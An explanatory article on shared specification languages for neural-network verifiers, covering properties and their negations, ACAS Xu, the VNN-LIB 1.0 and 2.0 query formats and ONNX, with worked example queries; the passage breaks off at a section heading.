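# Shared specification languages for neural-network verification and testing

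## What does a neural-network verifier check, and what must it be told?

A specification language for neural networks is a formal notation for stating what a trained network must do, precise enough for a program to check the statement. A shared specification language is one that many programs accept, so an engineer can write a requirement once and use it with all of them. Verifiers, the programs that depend most heavily on such statements, try to prove that a network meets a requirement on every permitted input or to find an input on which it fails.

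A verifier reasons about a network's arithmetic, so it can cover a whole range of inputs at once. People usually assess a network by running it on a large collection of examples, but *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is not enough. The number of possible inputs is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample can still go wrong outside it.

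### Properties and their negations

A verifier treats a network as a mathematical function f. The function takes a vector x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another vector f(x), such as one score for each possible label. The network computes f(x) in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during verification.

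A property links a condition P on the input to a condition Q on the output:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

This is the form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give for the problem that most current verifiers address. They add that both conditions are usually linear, meaning that they compare weighted sums of the variables with fixed numbers. Verifiers then look for the opposite:

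an x such that P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not.

The property is true exactly when no such x exists, so determining whether one exists also determines whether the property is true. This formulation is useful because logic solvers and optimisation software already handle the problem of finding numbers that meet a set of constraints. A single such x also disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network.

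The search for a bad input is called a query, and it has two definite answers. *Sat*, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, so the property does not hold. *Unsat* means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two because "satisfiable" sounds like good news. A tool may also return *unknown*, when its method finishes without settling the question, or hit a *timeout*, and neither result is evidence for or against the property.

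A sat answer, which reports a violation, is easier to check than an unsat answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for verifiers, in which a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because that tool can produce the offending input. An unsat answer comes with no comparable evidence, although the organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof.

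### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x0 and x1, and two outputs:

Y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1)  
Y1 = ReLU(x1)

The outputs can be read as scores for two labels, and the network picks the label with the higher score. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so it picks label 0. A requirement might be that small changes to this input must not give label 1 the higher score. P(x) then limits each coordinate to within some distance ε of its original value, and Q is the condition Y0 ≥ Y1.

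This kind of requirement is called local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a general network as the requirement that every input within a distance δ of a given point receive the same label as that point. Distance here is the largest change in any one coordinate.

In the small example, the worst case occurs when x0 is as low and x1 as high as P allows. Then Y0 = 0.4 − 2ε and Y1 = 0.2 + ε, so the smallest margin, Y0 − Y1, is 0.2 − 3ε. This formula applies for ε up to 0.2, beyond which the ReLUs start to cut values off at zero. At ε = 0.05 the smallest margin is 0.05, so the property holds and the right answer to the query is unsat. At ε = 0.1 the smallest margin is −0.1, and the right answer is sat because the input (0.5, 0.3) is a counterexample, with scores of 0.2 and 0.3.

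The property stops holding at ε = 1/15, or about 0.067. At ε = 0.07, the inputs that break it fill only one part in 784 of the permitted square, so a hundred random tests would probably all pass. This network has only two inputs, while an image classifier may have thousands.

A verifier must also be told whether a tie counts as a failure. In the example, the two scores can tie when ε = 1/15. The requirement Y0 ≥ Y1 allows a tie, so its negation is the strict inequality Y0 < Y1. A tool that accepts only "less than or equal" would search for Y0 ≤ Y1 instead, find the tie and return sat, even though the property holds. Liu and colleagues define robustness with a strict "greater than", so a tie is a failure under their definition.

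Even the word "robustness" must be defined precisely. Cordeiro and colleagues define it as a limit on how far the output vector may move, without reference to labels. In the example network, Y0 can move by 0.1 in either direction at ε = 0.05, so the network fails a limit of 0.05 on output movement even though its predicted label never changes.

The negated property has more cases when there are more than two labels. If label 0 must score highest among ten, a counterexample is an input for which at least one of the other nine labels scores higher than label 0. The query must cover all nine cases, because if it omits one, the verifier could return unsat even though a counterexample exists.

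### How the tools look for an answer

Liu and colleagues sort verification methods by whether they use reachability, optimisation or search, and many methods combine these. For someone writing specifications, it is more useful to group back ends into four families. A back end is any tool that receives the translated specification.

Some verifiers search with logic or integer-programming solvers. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it returns zero). Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and the query becomes a list of linear inequalities. In the example at ε = 0.05, both ReLUs must be active, so the query reduces to x0 < 2·x1. This is impossible because x0 is at least 0.55 and 2·x1 is at most 0.5, so the verifier returns unsat.

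Verification is difficult because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Their verifier, Reluplex, delays choosing a state for each ReLU as long as it can, and in their experiments most ReLUs never needed one chosen.

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network from the limits on the previous layer. At ε = 0.05, this gives Y0 ≥ 0.3 and Y1 ≤ 0.25, which proves the property without any search. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, propagates linear formulas instead of numbers and splits the problem into smaller pieces where the limits are too loose.

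Reachable-set methods represent the whole set of permitted inputs as a geometric shape, pass it through the network, and compare the resulting set of outputs with Q. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are symmetric many-sided solids, while nnenum and NNV use star sets, which are more flexible.

Falsifiers only search for counterexamples. SobolBox, for instance, treats the network as a black box, samples inputs evenly across the permitted region and then refines the most promising ones. It also reports unsat when the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation, but its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

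The boundaries are loose in practice. A verifier will often run a quick falsifier first and attempt a proof only if that finds nothing.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never returns unknown and every violation it reports is real. Under these definitions, a verifier that reports a false violation is incomplete but can still be sound.

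Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. For example, suppose the two-input network, still with ε = 0.05, is checked against a new property, Y0 + Y1 ≤ 0.7. The property holds because both ReLUs are active, so the sum equals x0, which never exceeds 0.65. Plain bound propagation computes upper bounds of 0.5 for Y0 and 0.25 for Y1, and adds them to get 0.75. Each bound is correct, but no input reaches both, because Y0 peaks at x1 = 0.15 and Y1 at x1 = 0.25. A sound verifier that has only these bounds must answer "unknown".

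The tool can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If it handles values of x1 below 0.2 and above 0.2 separately, the limit on the sum is 0.7 in each case, and the proof succeeds. This is the idea behind "branch and bound". A tool that can keep splitting for as long as necessary can be complete, but it may still reach a time limit first, so users will see inconclusive results from complete verifiers too.

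Soundness proofs usually apply to an algorithm that uses exact real numbers, but the program that implements it usually uses rounded ones. Katz and colleagues proved the Reluplex procedure sound but acknowledged that their floating-point implementation did not guarantee soundness.

### The network file

A verifier needs the function f as well as the property. Developers train networks in different software frameworks, each with its own storage format, and the common format for exchanging them is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file describes a network as a graph. Each node applies one operator from a published list, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and the connections show which results feed into which nodes. According to the introduction on the ONNX project's site, each file stores constants such as trained weights as "initializers" and records which version of the operator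 list it uses, since definitions change between versions.

The two-input network needs only a matrix multiplication node, with the weights 1, −1, 0 and 1 as its initializer, and a ReLU node. The formal ONNX specification requires the graph to have no cycles and defines a model used for prediction as a stateless function. The same input should therefore always give the same output, unless the model uses random operators, so a verifier can treat the file as f.

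An ONNX file gives the names, types and shapes of the inputs and outputs. It need not record that an input is a distance in feet, that a low score is better than a high one, or what the network is supposed to do. P and Q must therefore be specified separately. In the competition, each task consists of the ONNX file, a second file that states P and Q in the query language VNN-LIB, and a time limit.

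### A real requirement: ACAS Xu

The oldest standard benchmark in the field is based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn when another (the "intruder") is nearby. Its developers had focused on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

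Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn. The network's choice is the option with the lowest score, whereas in the two-input example it was the one with the highest.

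Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship:

- if the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres),
- the ownship's speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second,
- then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

The query keeps the three input conditions and looks for a "clear of conflict" score above 1,500. A verifier also needs a range for each angle and an upper limit on the distance, which this wording doesn't give, so somebody has to supply them. Somebody also has to convert feet and radians to the rescaled numbers the networks use.

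Property 1 also does not guarantee that the network advises "clear of conflict", because a score of at most 1,500 may not be the lowest of the five. Property 2 keeps the same input conditions and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst option. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later judged these acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A sat answer shows that a network violates the written requirement, but sometimes the requirement needs changing.

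In 2017 Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, using about four and a half days of computing time, and timed out on the other four. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries, including property 1 on all 45 networks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violated.

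### What a shared language is for

According to *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), the ACAS Xu properties were originally written into the code of Reluplex itself, so people who wanted to try a different verifier had to rewrite them in another format. Each rewrite takes effort and risks changing a limit, a unit or the direction of an inequality without anyone noticing. With a shared language, an engineer would write property 1 once, and software would translate it for each verifier. Results from different verifiers would then be comparable, and a new verifier could check existing requirements from the start. Cordeiro and colleagues want to use the same specification for training as well, because researchers have found mismatches between the objective used to train a network and the property later verified, even for simple robustness. All of this depends on the translation preserving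 the meaning of the original statement, including details such as how ties are handled.

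## Why did verifiers need a common format, and what did VNN-LIB 1.0 provide?

Before 2021, there was no standard way to give a verifier a property. Shriver and colleagues listed how 13 verifiers of the period took in their properties:

| How the user stated the property | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| In the verifier's own source code | Reluplex, Neurify |
| In RLV, a format that also described the network | Planet, BaB, BaBSB |
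| In a Julia program that called the verifier | MIPVerify |
| In a Python program that called the ERAN toolkit | DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly |
| In a Python program that called the verifier | Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet |

Adding a new kind of property to Neurify required writing code and recompiling the verifier. The eight tools in the last three rows had five different programming interfaces, so a script written for one interface didn't work with another. Networks were a little easier to share, because seven of the 13 tools could read ONNX files. But each of the seven supported only some ONNX operators. The ERAN tools supported 22, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each.

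Researchers therefore tended to test their verifiers on whatever benchmarks they could load. ACAS Xu was popular enough that people converted it repeatedly, to RLV for BaB and BaBSB, and to ONNX for RefineZono, with the properties again in program code. Neurify's developers had used the DAVE benchmark to check 200 properties of a self-driving network, but the network was in Neurify's private format and the properties were in its source code. By 2021 no other verifier had used DAVE. Shriver and colleagues blame the format, though DAVE was also a harder case than ACAS Xu, because some of its properties restrict the input in ways that a separate range for each pixel cannot describe.

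They also counted how often the tools and benchmarks of the time worked together. Of the 223 pairings of verifier and benchmark that looked feasible across 19 benchmarks, only 68 worked without extra software. nnenum could run just one of the 19 benchmarks. File formats were one cause, but some tools also lacked support for the network structures or the kinds of property involved.

### SOCRATES: everything in one file

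Pham, Li and Sun (2020) also complained about incompatible inputs and, in *SOCRATES*, proposed a single file for the whole task, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Separate parts of the file specify the network's layers, the property and the analysis algorithm. A local robustness property needs only four entries: the type of robustness, the original input, the distance measure and the maximum distance.

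Other properties are written in a small logical language, in which a condition on the inputs implies a condition on the outputs. A property can mention two inputs at once, so the language can express global robustness (any two similar inputs get the same label) and a form of fairness (two people who differ only in a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, get the same label). The team collected 12,347 tasks, many from earlier publications, and had not found a task they could not express.

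VNN-LIB 1.0 can state neither of those two-input properties, so a lack of expressiveness does not explain why SOCRATES lost out. Shriver and colleagues objected that storing the network with the property means storing it again for every new property, and that users would need new software to convert their networks, whereas most machine-learning frameworks already worked with ONNX. A SOCRATES file can point to separate weight files, which weakens the first objection. The conversion problem was probably more serious. Pham and colleagues had considered ONNX but decided that it lacked features needed for analysis, and they admitted that ordinary users might find the SOCRATES format cumbersome. A year later the verifier competition chose ONNX and VNN-LIB, which gave tool developers a strong reason to support those instead.

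### From first draft to competition standard

VNN-LIB dates from 2019. Its six authors included Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who had also worked on Reluplex. When the organisers of VNN-COMP announced the first competition, for 2020, they named progress on VNN-LIB as a goal and cited SMT-LIB as an example of how a shared format could help a field.

That first competition had no winner. Teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors, and *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the results as incomparable. The rules changed in 2021, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). Networks now came as ONNX files and properties as VNN-LIB files, and the organisers ran all 12 teams' tools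 on rented machines of equal cost. A standard format for counterexamples followed in 2022.

The draft in use in 2021 covered only 17 ONNX operators, and networks with one flat list of inputs and one flat list of outputs. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) later gave a fuller account, with 21 operators. It left out residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. The competition had already included a residual network in 2021, so it went beyond the written standard, and in effect VNN-LIB 1.0 was whatever the competing tools would accept.

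Version 1.0 is still in use. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, tools fell back on a query's 1.0 file when its 2.0 version contained something they did not recognize.

### What VNN-LIB took from SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB is the common language of SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that check whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be made true. VNN-LIB borrowed its notation, which puts the operator first inside brackets, so x ≤ 3 becomes `(<= x 3)`. It also borrowed the idea of writing a query as a list of assertions. The solver looks for values that make them all true.

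Cordeiro and colleagues place VNN-LIB within the part of SMT-LIB called QF_LRA, for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. "Linear" means that formulas can add variables and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. "Quantifier-free" means that the language has no "for all", so a VNN-LIB file has to describe a violation of the property instead of the property itself.

Unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains the whole problem, a VNN-LIB file leaves out the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is deliberate, because it lets a verifier work on the same ONNX file that the developer will deploy. The drawback is that a VNN-LIB file has no complete meaning on its own.

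### The two-input example as a VNN-LIB file

Here is the earlier robustness query for the network with outputs Y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1) and Y1 = ReLU(x1). The original input is (0.6, 0.2), and each coordinate may change by up to 0.05.

```
; Label 0 must keep the higher score near (0.6, 0.2)
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.55))
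(assert (<= X_0 0.65))
(assert (>= X_1 0.15))
(assert (<= X_1 0.25))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The first line is a comment. The next four lines declare four real variables. A VNN-LIB tool treats `X_0` and `X_1` as the network's first and second inputs, and `Y_0` and `Y_1` as its outputs, whereas an SMT solver would treat all four as arbitrary names. Nothing else in the file refers to the network, so the same query would run on any network with two inputs and two outputs.

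The four assertions in the middle express condition P, which confines the input to a small square around (0.6, 0.2). The last assertion negates Q by requiring that label 1 score at least as high as the expected label. To check a distance of 0.1 instead, the user would change the four limits to 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3.

The last line uses "greater than or equal" where the exact negation is a strict inequality, so it has the problem with ties described earlier. This makes no difference here because the scores never tie within these limits. Real files do the same. CAISAR, a platform that generates VNN-LIB files from a higher-level language, has a test in which the correct label must score at least as high as every other label, and the output line it generates uses `>=`.

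### Ten classes

With ten labels, the query has to cover all nine rivals of label 0. The last assertion then becomes a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or":

```
(assert (or
  (>= Y_1 Y_0)
  (>= Y_2 Y_0)
  (>= Y_3 Y_0)
  (>= Y_4 Y_0)
  (>= Y_5 Y_0)
  (>= Y_6 Y_0)
  (>= Y_7 Y_0)
  (>= Y_8 Y_0)
  (>= Y_9 Y_0)
))
```

Writing nine separate assertions here is an easy mistake. All assertions in a file must hold at the same time, so the verifier would search for an input on which the other nine labels all score at least as high as label 0. It would therefore pass a network whose only error is sometimes classifying a 0 as an 8.

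Each alternative here is a single comparison, although CAISAR would still wrap it in an `and`. Other properties need several comparisons in each alternative, joined by `and`. For example, a property might require that an ACAS Xu network never advise a strong left or a strong right turn in some situation. These networks advise the action with the lowest score, so a violation has two alternatives, one for each turn, and each compares that turn's score with the other four.

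The language allows deeper nesting than this, but the tools may not handle it well. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, note that most verifiers are optimised for a plain list of either alternatives or joint conditions on the outputs. Another option is to split the query across several files. For a five-label network, CAISAR's developers first generated a single file with four alternatives, and later switched to four files with one rival label each. The property then holds only if all four answers are unsat.

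### Properties that version 1.0 could not state

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query covers one run of one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) This limits which properties a query can express. A monotonicity property, for example, might require that raising an applicant's income never lower their credit score. This property compares two runs of the network, but version 1.0 has names for the inputs and outputs of only one. It also has no names for values inside the network.

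Users worked around this by merging networks. They could build an ONNX file that contained two copies of the credit model, then write an ordinary query about the combined network. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier cannot then reuse results from one copy for the other, and that the file it checks is no longer the one that people deploy.

### No grammar, no number types, no defined meaning

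Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, a complete set of rules for which texts are valid queries. Each team wrote its own parser, the part of a program that reads the file, and Roy and colleagues say that the resulting variants were incompatible. The closest thing to a definition may have been an example parser script that Stanley Bak wrote for the competition. The documentation of *vnnlib*, a Python package for reading these files, describes what the package accepts by comparison with that script.

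The published descriptions do not agree with each other either:

- CAISAR's files declare each variable and write `X_0`. The version 1.0 example in Roy and colleagues' paper has no declarations and writes `X0`.
- Demarchi and colleagues require variable names to match the names in the ONNX file. In the draft that Shriver and colleagues describe, `X` always means the input and `Y` the output.
- For tensors with several dimensions, Demarchi and colleagues allow a single running index. They call the numbering row-major, but their formula is for column-major order. In an array with two rows and three columns, `X_1` is the second number in the first row according to the words, and the first number in the second row according to the formula.
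- Afzal and colleagues say that the format supports linear constraints in general. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 lacked. So it is unclear whether a user could count on writing even Y0 + Y1 ≤ 0.7.

Version 1.0 also lacked a formal semantics, a rule that turns each query into an exact mathematical question. Even the output condition could be read in opposite ways. Demarchi and colleagues describe it as the set of safe outputs, while the competition rules treat the file as a description of a counterexample. In Demarchi and colleagues' example, a cruise-control network must keep a car's acceleration between −3 and 1. If a user copied those limits into a file and gave it to a competition tool, the tool would look for an input that produces an acceleration inside the limits. It would find one straight away and report a violation, even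 if the network always stayed within them.

Roy and colleagues add that without a semantics, nobody can prove that a verifier answers its queries correctly or that a tool such as CAISAR generates the right ones. ONNX has the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition.

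The lack of number types also made version 1.0 less rigorous. Its files declare variables as `Real`, but networks run on rounded floating-point numbers, and users could not specify which arithmetic the verifier should use. In CAISAR's files, for example, a distance of 0.01 is written with 59 decimal places, the exact value of the 64-bit number closest to 0.01. A verifier that calculates with 32-bit numbers would have to round it again.

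### Long files and negation by hand

The remaining faults make the format inconvenient and can also lead to mistakes. Version 1.0 treats every element of a tensor as a separate variable, so each pixel value needs a declaration, a lower limit and an upper limit. A 28 × 28 greyscale image with ten labels needs 2,362 lines before the output condition, and a 224 × 224 colour image needs more than 450,000. In mathematical notation, local robustness takes one line for an image of any size.

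The format also has no way to refer to a dataset. People usually want to know whether a network is robust around every image in a test set, and checking 100 images typically takes 100 files. Each file contains the pixel limits for one image, but the information about which image and dataset they came from stays in the script that generated the files.

Cordeiro and colleagues count the need to negate properties by hand as a lack of expressiveness. For properties of the form "P implies Q", it is more of an inconvenience, because the format can express the negation and the person writing it just has to get it right. For the cruise-control network, this means changing "at least −3 and at most 1" to "below −3 or above 1", which requires replacing "and" with "or".

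A program that generates the files can handle their length, the datasets and the negation, but it can't make up for the missing grammar and semantics, because its developers still need to know how each verifier will interpret the files. Matthew Daggitt, of the University of Western Australia, led an effort with the original VNN-LIB team to supply a grammar and semantics. He circulated a draft in July 2025 (Daggitt (2025), in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*) and announced the finished version that December (Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*).

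## What can be written in VNN-LIB 2.0, and what does a query mean?

Roy and colleagues set out the theory behind VNN-LIB 2.0 in May 2026, five months after its release. Version 2.0 uses the same bracketed notation as 1.0 and still keeps the network in an ONNX file. It adds a formal grammar, number types, queries about several networks at once, and a rule that turns each valid query into an exact mathematical question.

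Every query starts with a version line, followed by one or more network declarations and then any number of assertions. Here is the earlier robustness query for the network with outputs Y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1) and Y1 = ReLU(x1), rewritten in the grammar that Roy and colleagues print:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.55) (<= X[0] 0.65)))
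(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.15) (<= X[1] 0.25)))
(assert (> Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The version line lets a tool detect when it cannot read a file, so it can print a sensible error message. The last assertion is now strict, so a tie no longer counts as a violation.

### Declaring a network

A declaration names the network and gives each input and output a variable name, an element type and a shape. Above, `float32` is ONNX's 32-bit floating-point type, and `[2]` means a list of two numbers. A single 224 × 224 colour image might have the shape `[1,3,224,224]`.

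According to one account, version 1.0 required variable names to match those in the ONNX file. In 2.0, the query's author can choose any names. The verifier matches declared inputs and outputs to those in the file by their order, and the user specifies which file belongs to which network declaration when starting the verifier. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that a query keeps working after someone re-exports a model, which often changes its internal names. However, mistakes in the order can go unnoticed. If a network takes two camera images of the same size and the author lists them in the wrong order, the types and shapes still match, so the verifier reports no error.

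A network can now have several inputs and outputs of different types. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, a network takes an image and ten metadata numbers, and returns a bounding box in 16-bit integers and a thousand class scores in 32-bit floating point.

Assertions refer to single elements of a tensor by position, so `X[0,2]` is the element in row 0, column 2. Indices start at zero, and each dimension needs one. This removes the confusion in 1.0 over whether a running index goes along rows or down columns, but it also means that an assertion cannot refer to a whole row or image. A robustness query for a 28 × 28 greyscale image still needs a lower and an upper limit for each of its 784 pixels. With one limit per line, the part before the output condition shrinks from 2,362 lines to 1,572, because only the separate variable declarations disappear.

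### What an assertion can state

An assertion can add, subtract, multiply and negate numbers, and compare the results with `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`, `==` or `!=`. It can combine comparisons with `and` and `or`. The grammar has no "not" and no "implies", so people still have to negate properties by hand. It also has no scientific notation, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ must be written as 0.00001.

A single comparison in VNN-LIB 2.0 can involve both inputs and outputs. This is useful when the permitted output range depends on the input, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark from the verifier competition. Its proposers had approximated an aircraft-taxiing controller with simple linear formulas and wanted to check that the network's output always stayed within a margin of the formula's value. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers worked around the limits of VNN-LIB by adding a connection that carried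 the inputs through to the output, followed by a linear layer that evaluated the formula. In 2.0 they could write the formula in an assertion without changing the network.

The grammar also allows `(* X[0] X[1])`, the product of two variables, which makes a query non-linear. Sources conflict on whether this is new. Roy and colleagues say in one place that 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, but elsewhere list non-linear arithmetic among the new features. Ladner and colleagues also count it as new. Version 1.0 had no grammar that could resolve the conflict.

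VNN-LIB 2.0 has no division and no functions such as sine. The ml4acopf benchmark, which checks a network's predictions for an electrical grid, needs sines and cosines to calculate whether a prediction breaks the physical limits. The benchmark includes that calculation in the ONNX file because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express it, and 2.0 cannot either.

### Values inside a network

Authors can also name values that a network computes along the way, using `declare-hidden`:

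```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-hidden Z float32 [2] "pre_relu")
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
```

Here "pre_relu" is the ONNX file's name for the tensor that the matrix multiplication outputs, before the ReLUs. `Z[0]` is therefore x0 − x1. If a new query keeps the input limits from the robustness query but replaces the last assertion with `(assert (< Z[0] 0.0))`, the verifier looks for an input that makes the first ReLU inactive. Within those limits, x0 − x1 is at least 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, so the right answer is unsat.

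Roy and colleagues suggest using hidden variables to reason about attention mechanisms, or about the compressed representation that an encoder network passes to a decoder. Hidden-variable declarations are the only ones that depend on a name inside the ONNX file, so re-exporting a model can break a query that contains one.

### Monotonicity: two runs of one network

To compare two runs of a network, the author declares it twice. The next query concerns the requirement that raising x0, with x1 unchanged, must never lower Y0:

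```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [2]))

(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

X and Y are the input and output of one run, and V and W are the input and output of the other. The assertions describe a violation, in which x0 does not decrease from one run to the other, x1 stays the same, and Y0 decreases.

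No pair of inputs can do this. Write the inputs as (x0, x1) and (v0, x1), with v0 ≥ x0. Subtracting x1 from both sides gives

v0 − x1 ≥ x0 − x1.

ReLU never decreases when its argument increases, so

ReLU(v0 − x1) ≥ ReLU(x0 − x1).

The left side is `W[0]` and the right side is `Y[0]`, which contradicts the last assertion. The answer is unsat, so the property holds for every input. Rounding does not change this result, because it can make two different numbers equal but cannot reverse their order.

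Swapping the roles of x0 and x1 in the query changes the answer to sat, because moving from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3) lowers Y0 from 0.4 to 0.3. The counterexample now consists of two inputs, one for each declaration.

The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, which its organisers supplied only in version 2.0.

### Telling the verifier that two networks match

The line `(equal-to f)` in the example requires the user to supply the same ONNX file for both declarations, so two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. The weaker statement `isomorphic-to` requires two networks to have the same graph of operators but allows different weights. It is useful for comparing a network with a retrained version or a quantised version, which uses less precise weights to save memory and time.

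| | `equal-to` | `isomorphic-to` |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | The same file | The same graph structure, with any weights |
| Shapes of inputs and outputs | Must match | Must match |
| Element types of inputs and outputs | Must match | May differ |
| Hidden variables | Must match in shape and type if they share a name | No restriction |

An equality or isomorphism statement must point to a declaration that contains neither kind of statement. A query that needs three copies of f therefore points the second and third copies directly at f. Roy and colleagues say that this rule prevents circular references without making the language less expressive, because equality and isomorphism are both transitive. That argument works for chains that use only one of the two relations, but not for chains that mix them. Suppose a query compares two runs of a network with two runs of its retrained version.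 The retrained network's first declaration can be declared isomorphic to the original, but its second can't then be declared equal to its first, because the first already contains an isomorphism statement. The query has to leave out one of the two facts, though a verifier could still detect that it had received the same file twice.

These statements can save work by letting a verifier reuse earlier results. If both runs in the monotonicity example have inputs between 0 and 1, the bounds the verifier computes for the values inside f also apply to g, so it doesn't have to compute them again.

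A verifier can also pair corresponding values in the two runs, which matters even more here because separate limits on the outputs are not enough. With inputs between 0 and 1, `Y[0]` and `W[0]` each lie between 0 and 1, which does not rule out `W[0] < Y[0]`. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges does not help. If x0 and v0 both lie between 0.6 and 0.7 and x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.3, both outputs range from 0.3 to 0.5, and still smaller ranges would overlap in the same way. But a verifier that subtracts the paired values before the ReLUs gets v0 − x0, which cannot be negative, and the proof follows immediately. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, takes a related approach: its developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it handles the new queries with zonotopes that track relations between inputs and between networks.

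Roy and colleagues say that sharing deductions "drastically" improves efficiency, but their paper contains no timings. The size of the benefit will depend on the verifier, which is allowed to ignore the statements and treat the two networks as unrelated.

### The old method: merging the files

Under 1.0, people had to merge both runs into one ONNX file. For the two-input network, this file could have four inputs, four outputs and a 4 × 4 weight matrix, with one copy of the original weights in the top left corner, another in the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere. The condition v0 ≥ x0 could also cause a problem, because many tools expected a separate range for each input. A common workaround is to make the increase a separate input, d, and add a layer that computes v0 = x0 + d.

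The user also had to trust the program that merged the files. In 2.0, the verifier receives the original file and relates the two runs itself.

### What a model format must supply

The meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on what `float32` means and what function an ONNX file computes. But ONNX has no formal semantics, and its developers keep releasing new versions. A working group began writing precise definitions for part of ONNX in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

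They solve this by defining VNN-LIB in terms of a *network theory*, a list of definitions that any model format must supply. They write it as Ψ, the Greek letter psi. It contains three groups of definitions:

- **The objects.** The format must say which element types exist and how it represents tensors and models. It also needs a way to refer to the output of any node and to list a model's final outputs in order.
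- **Their types.** It must say when a written number belongs to an element type. For instance, "1" might count as both a `float64` and an `int32`, and "1.1" only as a `float64`. It must also give the type and shape of each tensor, of each model's inputs and outputs, and of each node output, and say when two models are isomorphic.
- **Their meaning.** It must say which set of numbers each element type stands for, which mathematical tensor each stored tensor represents, and which function a model uses to compute each node's output. It must also define the comparisons and arithmetic operations.

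VNN-LIB refers to these definitions without specifying them. If a future ONNX release adds a floating-point type, someone has to update the network theory for ONNX, but VNN-LIB can stay the same. Another format, such as PyTorch's own model files, could supply a network theory too.

VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the meaning of the network, the hardest part to define, to ONNX. This keeps the standard stable. A query has an exact meaning if the network does, but ONNX does not yet guarantee that. If two verifiers interpret an ONNX operator differently, the VNN-LIB standard does not determine which one is right.

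### Typing rules that affect authors

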